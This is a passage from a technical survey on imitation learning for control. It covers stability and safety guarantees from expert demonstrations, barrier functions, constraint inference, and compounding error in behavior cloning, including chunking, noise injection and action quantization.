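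The lowest achievable regret grows at most like the logarithm of the number of steps if none of these hidden changes affects the optimal gain, and like the square root if some do. Over a million steps, that is about 14 versus 1,000, up to constant factors. Liu's bounds also imply that if every entry of A and B is uncertain, some hidden changes affect the optimal gain unless A is zero. An optimal expert's demonstrations therefore lack information that a learner would need to stay optimal on a slightly different system.

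### A nonlinear expert and n + 1 demonstrations

The derivation above assumed a linear expert and an unknown linear system. *Learning to Control from Expert Demonstrations* (Sultangazin, Pannocchi and colleagues, 2022) allows both to be nonlinear but assumes that the learner knows the system's equations. The only assumptions about the expert are that its policy is smooth and stabilizes the system.

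The method first turns the nonlinear system into a linear one. This is possible for feedback linearizable systems, where a change of coordinates and a choice of input can cancel the nonlinear terms. For example, suppose an upright pendulum has angle θ and angular acceleration sin θ + u, where u is the input. Setting u = v − sin θ makes the acceleration equal to v, a new input that the controller can choose freely. The learner must know the sin θ term to cancel it.

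For a system with n state components, Sultangazin and colleagues then take n + 1 demonstrations of length T. In the trivial one, the system rests at the target and the expert does nothing. The states of the other n must be linearly independent at every moment, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. All n + 1 demonstrations are then "affinely independent". In the new coordinates, let the columns of Z(t) be the states of the n nontrivial demonstrations at time t, and let the columns of V(t) be the corresponding inputs.

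At each moment, the learned controller finds the weights ζ for which Z(t)·ζ equals the current state and applies the input V(t)·ζ. The transformed system is linear, so a weighted sum of demonstrations is another possible trajectory, and without disturbances the weights stay constant. When the demonstrations end at time T, the controller restarts from their beginning with new weights.

One such cycle takes the state from z to Z(T)·Z(0)⁻¹·z. The product Z(T)·Z(0)⁻¹ resembles X₊·G in the stabilization theorem. Z(0)⁻¹ expresses the current state in terms of demonstrated states, and Z(T) shows where those states ended up. Because the expert stabilizes the system, the entries of Z(T) approach zero as the demonstrations get longer. For long enough demonstrations, the norm of Z(T)·Z(0)⁻¹ is below 1, so every cycle shrinks the state by at least a fixed factor. The learner can compute this norm to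 check whether the demonstrations are long enough.

With one state component, the controller rescales a single demonstration. If the expert took the state from 1 to 0.3 in two seconds, the learned controller takes it from 10 to 3 in two seconds and to 0.9 in the next two. A nonlinear expert starting from 10 might have acted quite differently. Because the dynamics are known, the learned controller is stable there regardless of what the expert would have done.

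This also limits what the theorem contributes. An engineer who knows the pendulum's equations can stabilize it without any demonstration, for instance by setting v to minus the angle minus twice the angular velocity. Demonstrations are useful for qualities that are hard to write down. Sultangazin and colleagues give the example of comfortable driving, but their theorem guarantees only stability. They also show how to choose among more than n + 1 demonstrations to minimize the worst-case departure from the expert's trajectories, within a class of interpolation schemes. That result covers only states between the demonstrated ones.

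They tested the method on a small quadrotor, the CrazyFlie 2.0. Its position, velocity and acceleration make up nine state components, so they needed ten demonstrations, including the trivial one. An existing nonlinear controller provided these in simulation. After checking both conditions on the data, they used two-second fragments to build the learned controller.

On the real quadrotor, both controllers flew a figure of eight and then held a fixed point, from five starting positions. The learned controller's errors were on the order of centimetres and comparable to the expert's, although it took longer to settle. The theory predicts that the error goes to zero during the final hover, but this did not happen with either controller. Sultangazin and colleagues attribute this to a delay of several milliseconds in sending commands, which their model leaves out.

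### Fitting noisy demonstrations under a constraint

Slips are useful when the dynamics are unknown, but only make the expert's policy harder to estimate when the dynamics are known. Two methods for fitting a linear policy to demonstrations take A and B as known and assume that the expert plays K·x plus random slips. Plain fitting chooses the gain that best matches the recorded actions, usually with a small penalty on large gains. Without slips, n independent states are enough to recover K. With slips and few demonstrations, the fitted gain can be unstable.

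In the scalar system with a = 2 and b = 1, a gain stabilizes the system if it lies between −3 and −1. Suppose an expert's gain is −1.2 and its actions have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gain fitted to one demonstration at x = 1 fails to stabilize the system about a third of the time. With 25 such demonstrations, the standard deviation of the fitted gain falls to 0.1 and the chance of instability falls to about 2 percent.

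Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, restrict the fit to stabilizing gains. They express this restriction as a linear matrix inequality in two new unknowns, much as in the data-driven test, but with the known A and B in place of recorded transitions. In the scalar example, the fitted gain is then stabilizing from the first demonstration, whereas plain fitting needed 25 demonstrations to be fairly safe from instability. Estimating K accurately still requires enough data, and a poor fit may end up just inside the stable range, where deviations die out very slowly.

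*Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used a stronger restriction, requiring the fitted gain to be optimal for some quadratic cost, which the learner doesn't need to know. In tests on random systems with four state components and on a model of a Boeing 747 in level flight, plain fitting sometimes produced policies with infinite cost, while the constrained method never did. The algorithm is a heuristic and may not find the best fit. With A and B known, however, anyone can verify the result without the demonstrations by computing the eigenvalues of A + B·K.

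The stronger restriction helps if the expert is optimal for some quadratic cost, but causes a lasting error otherwise. In the scalar example, the gains that are optimal for some positive weights on state and action lie between −2 and −1.5. The expert's gain of −1.2 is outside this range, so the fitted gain stays near −1.5 or below, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

Havens and Hu found the same bias in simulations with ten random systems and between 5 and 50 demonstrations. When the experts were stabilizing but close to instability, plain fitting often gave unstable policies. Fits restricted to stabilizing gains were stable at every sample size and followed the expert's trajectories more closely than fits with the optimality constraint. When the experts were optimal for a quadratic cost, the optimality constraint was hard to outperform, especially with few demonstrations.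 *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* reports that stability constraints also help neural-network policies most when data are scarce, because they reduce overfitting.

These methods get stability from the known dynamics, so coverage has a different role in them. With A and B known, the one-axis record no longer prevents certification, because the gain [−1 k₂] stabilizes that system for any k₂. But the demonstrations contain no information about k₂, since x₂ was always zero. A penalty on large gains sets k₂ to 0, which happens to be the expert's value. An expert with k₂ = −1 would have produced the same record, and the learner's policy would then have been stable but different from the expert's whenever x₂ was not zero.

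## How densely must demonstrations cover a nonlinear system's states?

In a linear system with n state variables, data from n linearly independent states are enough to determine the closed loop everywhere, because every other state is a weighted sum of them. This does not hold for nonlinear systems. If an engineer records how a car responds to steering at 50 and at 60 km/h, infinitely many response curves fit both records, and some of them differ widely at 55 km/h. Finite data contain no information about the states in between unless we assume a limit on how fast behavior changes from one state to the next.

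### From a point to the ball around it

The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for all x and y, so that moving the state by a distance d changes the value by at most L·d.

Suppose a scalar system follows x(t+1) = F(x(t)) under a fixed policy, where F is unknown and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Three recorded transitions start at −1, 0 and 1, and all end at 0. If F has Lipschitz constant L = 2, any start within 0.5 of a recorded one leads to a next state within 1 of zero. The three records therefore cover the whole range, and no system consistent with the data and this bound ever leaves it. If L = 4, each record covers a radius of only 0.25, and the state could jump from 0.5 to 2. Two more recorded transitions, from −0.5 and 0.5 to 0, would cover the rest of the range.

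A set of samples is an ε-net of a region if every point of the region lies within ε of a sample. Suppose a quantity with Lipschitz constant L must never be negative. If it is at least γ at every sample and ε ≤ γ/L, then it is nonnegative on the whole region. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls such guarantees violation-free. Random samples form an ε-net only with some probability, so the guarantee then comes with a confidence level.

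L must be assumed, much like the noise bound in the linear case. The data can show that an assumed L is too small but never that it is large enough, because F may have a spike between two samples. In the example, all slopes between recorded points are zero, and a learner that set L to zero would conclude that one record is enough.

L can also be very large. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, check a finite number of actions in each traffic situation and extend the result to neighboring actions. Their safety measure covers the next T steps, and if one step can stretch differences by a factor β > 1, its Lipschitz constant grows like β^T. With β = 1.5 and 20 steps, the factor is about 3,300, and the neighborhood that each check covers shrinks by the same factor. They also prove that for linear dynamics, a convex safety cost and action sequences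 fixed in advance, checking the corners of a region of actions is enough.

### Staying inside a set

Stability concerns where the state ends up, while safety, as control theorists use the word, means never leaving an allowed set. The policy that let the state jump to 500 was stabilizing but not safe. An aircraft in a holding pattern is safe, although it never settles anywhere.

A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. The allowed set therefore usually contains states from which failure is unavoidable, and a certificate has to identify a smaller set within it where a controller can keep the state forever. Control theorists call such a set control invariant.

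A control barrier function describes such a set by a single number h(x), which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, every state in a region around the set must have a permitted action u with

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly deep inside the set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge.

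For example, take a cart at distance x from a wall, with velocity ẋ = u. With h(x) = x and α(h) = h, the condition is u ≥ −x. The cart may approach at up to 10 m/s when it is ten metres from the wall and up to 1 m/s at one metre, and it must stop at the wall. A controller can use h to filter proposed actions, keeping any that satisfies the inequality and replacing any other with the closest one that does. The inequality involves only the present rate of change, so its Lipschitz constant does not grow with the length of the drive.

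### Learning a barrier function from an expert

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the allowed set S. The expert supplies state-action pairs (x_i, u_i), with every x_i in S. The learner draws a ball of radius ε around each x_i, with ε small enough that the union of the balls, D, stays within S. The expert's states therefore form an ε-net of D.

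Around D lies a thin layer N. A computer samples it with its own spacing ε′, and no expert actions are needed there. The learner then searches for a smooth function h that satisfies three conditions:

h(x_i) ≥ γ₁ at the expert's states, except those close to N

h(x_i) ≤ −γ₂ at the samples in N

∇h(x_i)·(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i) + α(h(x_i)) ≥ γ₃ at all of the expert's states

Let L_h be the Lipschitz constant of h, and let L_q be the Lipschitz constant of the left side of the third condition with u_i held fixed. The required densities are then ε ≤ γ₁/L_h, ε′ < γ₂/L_h and ε ≤ γ₃/L_q.

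The second condition prevents h from staying positive beyond D, where the demonstrations include no action for holding the state back. The learner has to treat the layer as forbidden, even though it may be harmless. The first condition exempts expert states closer to the layer than (γ₁ + γ₂)/L_h because h would have to be too steep to drop from γ₁ to −γ₂ over that distance.

If all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that h is a valid barrier function on D, and that the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside D and contains the balls around the non-exempt expert states. A controller then keeps the system in this set forever if it always picks actions that satisfy the barrier inequality and those actions don't change too abruptly with the state. The proof uses the expert's action at a nearby sample to show that a suitable action exists at each unvisited state. The controller may choose a different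 one, since it can check the inequality for any action. With the linear expert in the previous section, the learner had no such freedom because the dynamics were unknown.

Robey and colleagues also conclude that an expert should demonstrate steering directly away from the edge. The more directly the expert does this, the larger the margin in the third condition and the sparser the samples can be.

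Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a system with two state components, neither of which may exceed 1. The expert circled the origin at radii between 0.27 and 0.33, and further runs filled in a ring around these circles until ε was about 0.017. With γ₃ = 0.01, the third quantity can change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance around a sample that only just meets the margin. The certified set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.40. The center of the ring is also safe, but it isn't in the certified set because there were no demonstrations there. They also offer an extension that lets the learner avoid treating such a hole as forbidden if every path from the hole to the outside of S crosses the certified set.

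One step of this check is weaker than the theorem requires because it uses the slope at each sample for the Lipschitz constants, and the slope may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

Their other example involved two aircraft, with six state components between them, that had to keep a minimum distance apart. They trained a neural network as the barrier function, once on 400 runs of an automatic controller and once on flights by people playing a browser game. In simulation, both versions steered the aircraft away from each other for every starting position tested. These trials did not certify safety, because the theorem's conditions were not verified for the aircraft. The third condition is especially hard to verify for neural networks because it requires a bound on how fast the gradient of h changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for finding one except sampling.

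The dynamics need not be known exactly. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) use a model of the dynamics and an estimate of the state from camera images, each with a bound on its error. As in the definition of informative data, one control law must then work for every system within the bounds. The conditions again combine data density with Lipschitz constants. The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator.

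### Later methods need fewer samples

A net with the same spacing everywhere wastes samples deep inside the safe set, where a small error cannot carry the state out in one step. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, turned this observation into a bound. To certify that the set is invariant, the spacing may be as large as

ε = (δ + (1 − a)·d)/(L_h·L_f)

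Here d is the depth of the state inside the set, measured by the size of h. L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, δ is the margin at the samples, and a is a rate between 0 and 1 chosen when constructing h. With both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.5, the spacing can be at most 0.01 at the edge and 0.11 at depth 0.2. In two dimensions, states at that depth need 121 times fewer samples per unit of area than states at the edge. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension.

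*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) requires no model of the dynamics, only a known Lipschitz constant L for them. The data are single transitions, which can come from an expert or from experiments. The sampled states become the corners of triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts), and the barrier function W is linear on each triangle and negative inside the safe set. A triangle inside the set is certified if, from each corner, some recorded action leads to a state where W is below −b·L·c, where b bounds the slope of W and c is the size of the triangle, including differences between the actions at its corners. With b = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.1, W must be below −0.2 at those next states. Large triangles are acceptable wherever the next states land deep inside the set. The method finds W and the safe set together,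 and its guarantee is deterministic. Strong and colleagues demonstrated it on systems with two state components.

### Copying the policy itself

The learner can copy the expert's policy instead of learning a barrier, and ask how far the copy can be off between samples. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, study this for a nonlinear system whose dynamics and cost the learner doesn't know. The expert gives N demonstrations from random starting states in a ball of radius r around the target. The expert's policy has Lipschitz constant L*, and the learner fits a policy with Lipschitz constant at most L.

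If the samples form a δ-net of the ball and the copy is off by at most e at the samples, it is off by at most

(L + L*)·δ + e

anywhere in the ball, because on the way from the nearest sample the copy changes by at most L·δ and the expert's policy by at most L*·δ. The closed-loop guarantee follows from this bound. Suppose the expert shrinks every state by at least a factor ρ < 1 per step, and an error of size E in the action moves the next state by at most k·E. From the edge of the ball, the learner then ends up at most ρ·r + k·E from the target, so it stays in the ball if E ≤ (1 − ρ)·r/k.

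This guarantee is weaker than stability in the sense used so far, because the state settles only to within k·E/(1 − ρ) of the target. With ρ = 0.9, k = 1 and r = 2, an error of up to 0.2 is tolerable, but an error of 0.1 may leave the state as far as 1 from the target. For small errors, the extra cost over the expert's grows roughly in proportion to the error.

The proof assumes that the expert is exactly optimal for a smooth, strongly convex cost that discounts the future only slightly. It also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz and that the target is a resting point. The demonstrations do not include ρ, k or L*, so the learner needs to know more about the system and the expert to check whether its policy meets the condition.

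The error bound can require a very large number of demonstrations, N. For a fixed δ, the probability that the bound on the copy's error fails falls exponentially as N grows. But the rate depends on the probability that a random start lands in a given ball of radius δ/2, which in n dimensions is at most (δ/2r)ⁿ. One of the paper's experiments has four state components, r = 2, L = 1 and L* = 0.51. With these values, keeping the error below 0.1 requires δ of about 0.066, and on average about 13 million demonstrations pass before one starts in a given ball. Al Makdah and colleagues note that their bound is a worst case that gets looser as the demonstrations get longer.

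In the experiment, a policy with Lipschitz constant L = 1 matched the expert, while a policy restricted to L = 0.1 tracked its path less accurately. Disturbing the measurements barely changed the restricted policy's performance but worsened the other's. A small Lipschitz constant makes a policy less sensitive to measurement errors, but if the constant is smaller than the expert's, no amount of data will make the policy copy the expert accurately.

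### What full coverage costs

A grid that divides the range of each state component into ten intervals has 100 cells for two components, a million for six, and a trillion for twelve, the usual number for a quadrotor. At one sample per millisecond, collecting one sample in each of the quadrotor's trillion cells would take about 32 years of flying.

Finer nets need more points, and the increase is larger in higher dimensions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which uses the same argument to certify stability, cites the standard bound that (2D/ε)ᵈ balls of radius ε cover a region of diameter D in d dimensions. Halving ε multiplies this number by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. A grid with steps of 1/60, close to the spacing in Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional example, has 3,600 points in a unit square and about 47 billion in a six-dimensional unit cube.

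Only additional structure avoids this growth. Symmetry helps when some differences between states do not matter. For two aircraft that must not collide, only their relative position and relative heading matter, not where they are on the map or which way is north. This reduces the state from six components to three and the number of cells from a million to a thousand.

Polynomial dynamics help more. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that data-driven design for nonlinear systems can replace dense coverage with a rank condition if the engineer knows the basis functions that make up the dynamics. A polynomial of degree three in 12 variables has 455 coefficients, so under a fixed policy, 455 well-placed, exact transitions determine a closed loop of this form everywhere, compared with a trillion for the grid. The drawback is a much smaller model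 class, which excludes the real system if its dynamics contain a term outside the basis, such as one caused by a sudden loss of grip.

The third kind of structure is motion that stays near a low-dimensional surface. A quadrotor flying ordinary routes doesn't visit most combinations of position, tilt and spin, and if its states stay near a three-dimensional surface, a thousand cells cover them. Robey and colleagues rely on this when they note that demonstrations restrict attention to the states that matter. But the certificate then holds only within ε of the surface, so it no longer applies if a gust pushes the quadrotor further out. The forbidden layer around the demonstrations also extends in all twelve dimensions, so the computation may not get any easier even though the expert has fewer states to demonstrate.

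### Where does the unsafe region begin?

Safe demonstrations show that some states are allowed, but never that a state is forbidden. For example, if a driver always keeps to the middle of a mountain road, the record is the same whether the drop begins at the edge of the asphalt or ten metres beyond it. The barrier methods above get around this by taking S as given or by treating undemonstrated states as forbidden.

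More demonstrations of the same kind may not cover the dangerous states. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot steering around obstacles and found that some dangerous states never appeared in ordinary demonstrations, even as the number of demonstrations increased. They therefore pushed the robot toward the obstacles while the expert was driving, so that the demonstrations included recoveries. The learned policy collided in 19 percent of trials with pushes of up to 20 percent of the maximum turning rate, and in 7 percent with pushes of up to 60 percent. Random pushes did not improve safety. The method requires knowing where the obstacles are, and these test results do not certify that the policy is safe.

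If the edge is unknown, the expert's detours contain information about it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the objective the expert is minimizing, such as path length. If the dynamics allowed a path with a lower objective value and the expert did not take it, that path must break some unknown constraint. Suppose someone walks 14 metres between two points that are 10 metres apart. If the walker takes the shortest permitted path, at least one point on the straight line is forbidden.

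In the smallest example, the world is a grid of 25 cells, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations visit all but eight cells, which leaves 256 candidates. Adding the better-scoring paths that the expert avoided leaves three, which differ only in two cells. No better-scoring path goes through only one of these cells, so at least one of them is unsafe, but the data don't determine which.

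Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what this method can learn. If the state moves at most a distance Δ per step, the method can prove states unsafe only in the outermost layer of the unsafe set, which has thickness Δ. Any path to a deeper state must first pass through this layer, so the violation may have happened there. This limit does little harm when the goal is to avoid the unsafe set, because a system that never enters the layer never gets past it. But often the learner can identify only part of the layer. For example, if the demonstrator minimizes path length, a straight demonstration reveals nothing about the unsafe set, since no shorter path exists.

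On the grid, only visited cells count as certainly safe. A later paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, extrapolates by assuming a shape for the unsafe set, such as a box with unknown sides. A state counts as safe if it is safe under every box consistent with the data. To test this, the learner assumes the state is unsafe and checks whether any box still fits both that assumption and the data. The method exactly recovered the limits on a simulated quadrotor's three rotation rates from two demonstrations chosen to be informative. The unknown was a box with six sides, and the quadrotor's 12 state components hardly affected the result.

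The guarantee depends on the assumed shape. For a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes to describe, the method wrongly marked some safe states as unsafe when it used only two. Data alone cannot set an upper limit on the number of boxes, because an obstacle may exist that no demonstration came near. A generous limit known in advance restores the guarantee, but fewer states can then be certified as safe or unsafe.

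The inference also depends on the expert's reasons for choosing a path. If the expert's path may be up to 10 percent longer than necessary, the 14-metre walk rules out only paths shorter than about 12.7 metres. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) relaxes the requirement further by assuming only that small changes to the expert's path would not improve it. But if the expert took the detour for the view, the method will mark safe ground as forbidden, and the demonstrations may not reveal the mistake.

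## Do small errors on the expert's path stay small when the learner acts?

Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on the expert's actions. The policy's error on held-out demonstrations is often small, but those demonstrations contain only states that the expert visited. Once the learner acts, its errors carry it to other states, where it may err more and drift further from the expert's path. This is called compounding error.

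### The classic bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and at states on the expert's path the learner picks a wrong action with probability at most e. Start the learner and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same random events. They follow the same path until they first disagree. The first disagreement falls on step t with probability at most e, because the learner is still on the expert's path at that point. In the worst case it then pays the full cost of 1 in each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

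e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

With T = 100 steps per run and an error rate of e = 0.001 per step on the expert's path, a learner that always stayed on that path would average 0.1 errors per run, but the extra cost can be about 5 because errors can take the learner off the path. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of order T²·e in 2010. It grows with T² because the learner has T chances to leave the path, and each departure can affect up to T steps.

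DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the learner on states it reaches itself as well as those in the expert's demonstrations. The learner first trains on the demonstrations and then acts. The expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached. These labels are added to the training data, the learner retrains, and the cycle repeats.

The error rate e then refers to states that the learner itself visits. If a single wrong action adds at most r to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the total extra cost is at most r·T·e, which is 0.5 for r = 5 and the numbers above. If nobody can recover from a wrong step, as on a cliff edge, r can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. DAgger also needs an expert who answers on demand, and it has to run an unfinished policy to collect the labels, which is dangerous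 if some mistakes are irreversible.

### When longer tasks do not need more demonstrations

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that, even without any interaction, behavior cloning can often avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length (summarized in Cao and Xie's *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, 2026). The learner minimizes log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that its policy gives to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to pretrain language models. Summed over a demonstration, it measures how probable the policy makes the whole run, apart from a term for the system's dynamics that is the same for every policy.

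The simplest case has a short proof. Let Π be a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. The consistent set contains every policy in Π that reproduces all N demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a run with probability p survives N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−p·N). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving policy has

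p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/N

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, p is at most 1.7 percent, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. A departure adds at most T to the cost, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. The older bound still holds, but e is smaller for longer runs because each demonstration contains more of the expert's decisions. For experts who act randomly, the extra cost is of order T·√(ln|Π|/N).

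The proof requires that Π contain the expert's policy and that ln|Π| not grow with T. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| is proportional to T and the bound is quadratic in T again. The learner must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible for chess moves or words but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives the example of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. From N exact samples, a learner can reduce its error to about 1/N, but its probability of matching the function exactly at a new point can still be zero. Every step then counts as a departure from the expert, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

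### Two experts with identical demonstrations

With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small errors fade or grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* proves that they can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert. The proof uses the two pairs of system and expert mentioned at the start. If the free parameter in the construction is 0.4, they are

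A₁ = [1.4 0.6; −0.6 0.2], K₁ = [−1.4 −0.6; 0.6 0]

A₂ = [−0.9 0.6; 0 0.2], K₂ = [0.9 −0.6; 0 0]

and the action adds directly to the next state, so x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t). Without control, deviations die out in both systems, since the eigenvalues are 0.8 (twice) for A₁ and −0.9 and 0.2 for A₂. Both experts produce the same closed loop, which removes x₁ in one step and multiplies x₂ by 0.2.

The demonstrations in this part of the construction all start with x₁ = 0. From (0, 1), both experts play (−0.6, 0), and both systems move to (0, 0.2). The records from the two systems are identical, however many runs the learner sees.

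A linear policy that copies these actions has the gain [a −0.6; b 0], with a and b undetermined. It multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second. The first system is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations in x₁ grow by 15 percent per step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

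This is how the informativity test fails for stability combined with faithful imitation. With no control input, the first system corrects itself, because a positive x₁ drives x₂ negative and a negative x₂ pulls x₁ back. The demonstrated action cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁, so the learner has to correct x₁ through its own action, but the demonstrations never show which direction that action should push x₁.

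A learner that copies the linear expert exactly would never leave the axis x₁ = 0. The full construction therefore starts half of the runs in a second region. There, the expert brings the system exactly to the target, using an action that is an unknown nonlinear function of the state. Finitely many demonstrations do not determine this function, so the learner misses the target slightly in the x₁ direction, and the instability amplifies the error.

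Call a policy "simple" if it depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Let ε be the error a good learner can reach on the expert's own states. By the theorem, any learner that returns a simple policy has, for some pair in the family, an extra cost of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ·ε, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

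The result holds for any training algorithm, including methods that first infer a reward function, and even for a learner that knows the cost, provided it cannot interact further with the system. It requires the dynamics to be unknown, because a learner that knew them could discard all policies that fail to stabilize the real system.

In simulations of the construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the policy performed worse when it was run. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system is stable on its own and random actions do not react to the state.

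Policies that are not simple can sometimes keep errors from compounding. For example, suppose x(t+1) = ±2x(t) + u(t) and the learner doesn't know the sign. If it alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x, one of the two actions brings the state to zero, and at worst the state quadruples in magnitude first.

No such method works in general if the system may be unstable without control. For that case, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* proves that the extra cost can grow like 2ᵀ·ε until it reaches a constant, for every policy, including randomized ones and ones with memory. At that rate, an error of one in a million takes 20 steps to reach order 1. The proof needs a state with about 8·ln(2T) components, or 43 for a task of 100 steps.

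The same work also gives a positive result for expert data that are sufficiently spread out. In the example above, a single expert action at (1, 0) would distinguish the pairs, because its first component is −1.4 for one expert and 0.9 for the other. More generally, suppose the expert's states at each step after the first have a density that changes gradually, with little probability near the edge of the region it covers. If the policies are smooth and the expert stabilizes the system, the extra cost of behavior cloning grows only in proportion to T, even if the system is unstable without control. This is because two smooth policies whose actions nearly agree throughout a small ball must also have nearly the same slopes there, and the slopes determine whether a small deviation grows. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)², which is 100 when ρ = 0.9, where ρ is the rate at which deviations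 shrink under the expert.

### Acting without looking, and adding noise

These results leave two ways to keep small errors from growing: use a policy that isn't simple, or change how the expert collects the data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze a common robotics practice of each kind in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

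In action chunking, the policy observes the state, then plans and carries out several actions before observing it again. If the system is stable on its own, feedback from a wrong policy can do more harm than acting without feedback, which control engineers usually warn against. Suppose the real system is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), but the learner has wrongly inferred x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + u(t). It applies u = 0.9x, which would bring the inferred system to zero in one step. On the real system, this policy multiplies the deviation by 1.8 at every step.

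With chunking, the learner applies 0.9x once and then zero for the rest of the chunk, because its predicted state is already at the target. The real deviation jumps to 1.8 times its original size and then shrinks by 10 percent per step. It is 0.96 times its original size after a chunk of seven steps and 0.70 times after a chunk of ten, so the wrong policy is now stable on the real system.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for nonlinear systems. If the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the squared distance from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, regardless of T. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem assumes that the learned policy stabilizes the system implied by its own predictions, which ordinary training does not enforce.

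One test of the idea used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, with 100 expert runs. Carrying out somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting further ahead had only a small effect when the robot still replanned after every step. The policy chose positions for the robot's hand and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there, so the policy was controlling a system that was already stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

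For systems that may be unstable, the remedy is noise injection. The expert chooses an action, the system carries out that action plus a small random push, and the dataset contains the action the expert intended. The data therefore include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. Unlike DAgger, this method collects all data before training. If the expert stabilizes the system, and the policies and dynamics are smooth, the learner's squared distance from the expert's path is at most of order T/σ² times the squared error on the data, where σ is the size of the noise.

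Half of the runs in this theorem have no noise. In a nonlinear system, random pushes shift the average path, so noisy runs alone may not show what the expert does on its undisturbed path. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning only from noisy runs can leave an error of order σ⁴ that more data will not remove. With a mixture of noisy and noise-free runs, the noise can be as large as the system's smoothness allows.

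The noise need not be persistently exciting, or move the state in every direction, because the learner's errors enter the system through its actions, just as the noise does. Directions in which actions push the state strongly therefore get the most data, and the learner's errors grow slowly in directions that the noise barely reaches. Curvature spreads some error into other directions, but this error is proportional to the square of the deviation and stays small as long as the deviation does.

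In the example where the expert never left one axis, the action affects only x₁, so noise in the action never moves x₂. The record still certifies no controller for arbitrary starting states. But if every run starts with x₂ = 0 and nothing else disturbs the system, the learner's errors never move x₂ either. The noise guarantee covers this narrower goal, but not a gust that pushes x₂ away from zero.

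On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger or better. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones made the learned policy fail badly at high noise levels. These results concern staying close to the expert's path. Recovering from states far from that path is harder, and random pushes did not make the robot that Ciftci and colleagues trained around obstacles any safer.

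### Rounding continuous actions

Another approach is to make the actions discrete, so that log-loss can be used again. Many robot models divide the range of each motor command into bins and predict the bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Cao and Xie study what the rounding costs. If it changes an action by at most q, the system is stable and a random expert acts almost the same in neighboring states, the extra cost is at most of order

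T·√(ln(|Π|/δ)/N) + T²·q

More demonstrations reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. With T = 100 and q = 0.0001, the second term is about 1, compared with a maximum total reward of 100.

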